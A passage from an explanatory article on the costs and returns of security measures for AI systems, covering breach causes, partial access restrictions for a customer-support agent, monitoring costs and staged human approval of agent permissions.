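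Ordinary security controls address many of the ways attackers get into AI systems. In IBM's 2026 study, compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of AI breaches, and cloud misconfigurations also caused 27%, for a total of 54% if the two groups don't overlap. Neither necessarily involves tricking a model, and security teams have long known how to deal with both. They can update a compromised plug-in, replace its keys, and check which cloud storage is open to the internet. The theft through Salesloft's Drift connections was this kind of breach.

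If these causes produced 54% of the expected loss in the example, they would cost the company about $143,000 a year. A $50,000 programme of ordinary fixes would pay for itself by preventing only 35% of that $143,000. The fixes would also protect non-AI systems, so the true return could be higher.

The 54% is probably too high as a share of all losses. IBM counts attacks, but many of the recorded harms from agents involved no attacker. A better-configured cloud server won't stop an agent from choosing the wrong database. The sample is also small, with roughly 34 organisations for each cause. The most common cause isn't always the cheapest to fix, especially when the fault is in a supplier's plug-in.

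Some fixes count as both ordinary security and access restriction. For example, a storage folder that anyone can open is a cloud misconfiguration, and the fix is to restrict access to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends managing AI security within a company's existing security framework, which would at least keep two teams from competing for money to fix the same problem.

### Buying controls in parts

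A company can also buy only part of a control. Suppose the first $40,000 of the access programme gives the support agent its own account and limits lookups to the logged-in customer, and that this alone halves the expected loss, from $264,000 to $132,000. The net saving is then $92,000, more than the net saving from the complete programme. The other $80,000 would save only another $66,000, so the company shouldn't buy the rest. Monitoring would cost $60,000 and save about $61,000, so it would roughly break even.

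These figures are invented too, but the pattern is likely to be common, because the first few limits usually remove permissions the agent never needed, while later ones start to interfere with its work. A team can therefore rank measures by how much each would save on top of those already in place. For the support agent, limited lookups, logs the agent can't alter, and fixes for any exposed connections would probably come first. Approval for large refunds could follow. A design that tracks every piece of data would come much later, if at all.

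Markovic reports similar advice for permissions. Companies should begin with human approval, give an agent more freedom only after it has proved reliable, and keep the ability to revoke it. This limits the damage from early mistakes, and each stage gives the team better figures for deciding what to fund next.
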